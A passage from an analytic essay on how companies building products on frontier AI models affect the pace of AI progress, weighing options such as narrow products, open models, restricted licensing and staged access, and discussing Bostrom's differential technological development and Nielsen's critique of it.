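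The balance depends heavily on who uses the tool. If a lost day meant losing only a day of safety work, the tool would break even with 6,000 frontier researchers using it. But legislators and institutions lose that day too. If the lost day is equivalent to five days of safety work, the tool breaks even at 1,200 researchers. However, frontier researchers already have good agents, so the tool may help them by much less than 10%.

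### Choices short of refusal

A company that doesn't like its answer can often change the product instead of dropping it.

A developer can sell a narrow product instead of a general one. The legal-software company, for example, could sell its contract reviewer without releasing the general agent it runs on, which AI researchers could also use. The narrow product has a smaller market, so the company would make fewer sales and speed up frontier AI progress less.

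A developer can choose a different model. An older model from the same company makes little difference, because that company still gets the money and may retire the model within a year. An open model, which anyone can download and run, makes more of a difference. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence. A developer that spends $10 million on a closed model could therefore spend $1 million on an open one, and most of that would go to a hosting company.

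Some of this saving may not materialize. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity of demand just above one, so a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. If firms respond to a much larger price cut in the same way, they will spend as much as before and run the model more. The money would still buy chips, though less of it would reach the developers of the best models. *State of AI* also finds that firms still use closed models for the most valuable work, so many evidently think those models are worth the higher price.

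A developer can keep its technique private. ARC Evals did this in 2023, when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano wanted the team to eventually share considerably more, because he thinks a wider understanding of what AI can do reduces the risks. A commercial firm has less reason to hesitate about secrecy, since it also keeps the technique from competitors.

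A developer can decide whose research its product speeds up. The safety group could give its tool to universities and safety teams and refuse to license it to frontier developers. A frontier developer that wanted the tool enough could build a copy. Frontier research would then be no slower than if the group had never built the tool, but the safety researchers would still have theirs.

A lab can open access in stages, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This mainly serves to limit misuse, and it has little effect on the pace of research if the lab's own staff get access in the first stage. It may not cost the lab much revenue, because when chips are scarce the lab can start with the customers who pay the most.

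### Favouring defensive uses

A developer can also choose products that make the world safer, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the general idea in 2002 and called it differential technological development. He argued that people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He thought bans would often fail for technologies with large commercial potential, but that people could still influence which technology came first. A weapon does less harm if defences against it exist before many groups have it.

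The idea suits integration because a product company chooses what to build on a frontier model but rarely decides whether the model exists. Many dangers of frontier AI, such as cyberattacks, also have defences, but somebody has to turn these into products before hospitals or water companies can use them.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen is sympathetic to the idea but doubts that people can tell which technologies qualify as defensive. He gives five examples that could go either way. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. Vaccines protect people, but an attacker who has vaccinated its own side can spread a disease more safely. The other three are the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, brain–computer interfaces, and climate engineering. Some well-informed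 people have told him that brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive.

Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because it could help against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence defensive, and he wonders how much the label simply reflects what people fear most at the time. He also thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans, since a ban can be worth having even if some determined people get around it.

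Software that finds security flaws has the ambiguity that worries Nielsen, because a hospital can use it to repair its systems and a criminal can use it to break into them. Whether the product is defensive depends partly on who gets it first and how quickly they can act on what it finds. A firm that checks that its customers own the software they want to search has a better claim to call its product defensive than one that sells to anyone.

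Calling a product defensive doesn't change how much it speeds up the frontier, either. If the security firm spends $10 million a year on a frontier model, it adds the same 11 minutes as a firm that reviews contracts. The two firms differ in step 5, where protecting hospitals better may be worth far more than reviewing leases better.

Nielsen finds the label reasonably clear for technologies that already exist, such as fire-resistant building materials or safer aircraft, and much less clear for the long-run effects of new ones. He recommends regularly getting independent judgements from varied sources. For the security firm, that would mean asking people who don't profit from the product, and asking again whenever the product gets a more capable model or a new kind of customer.
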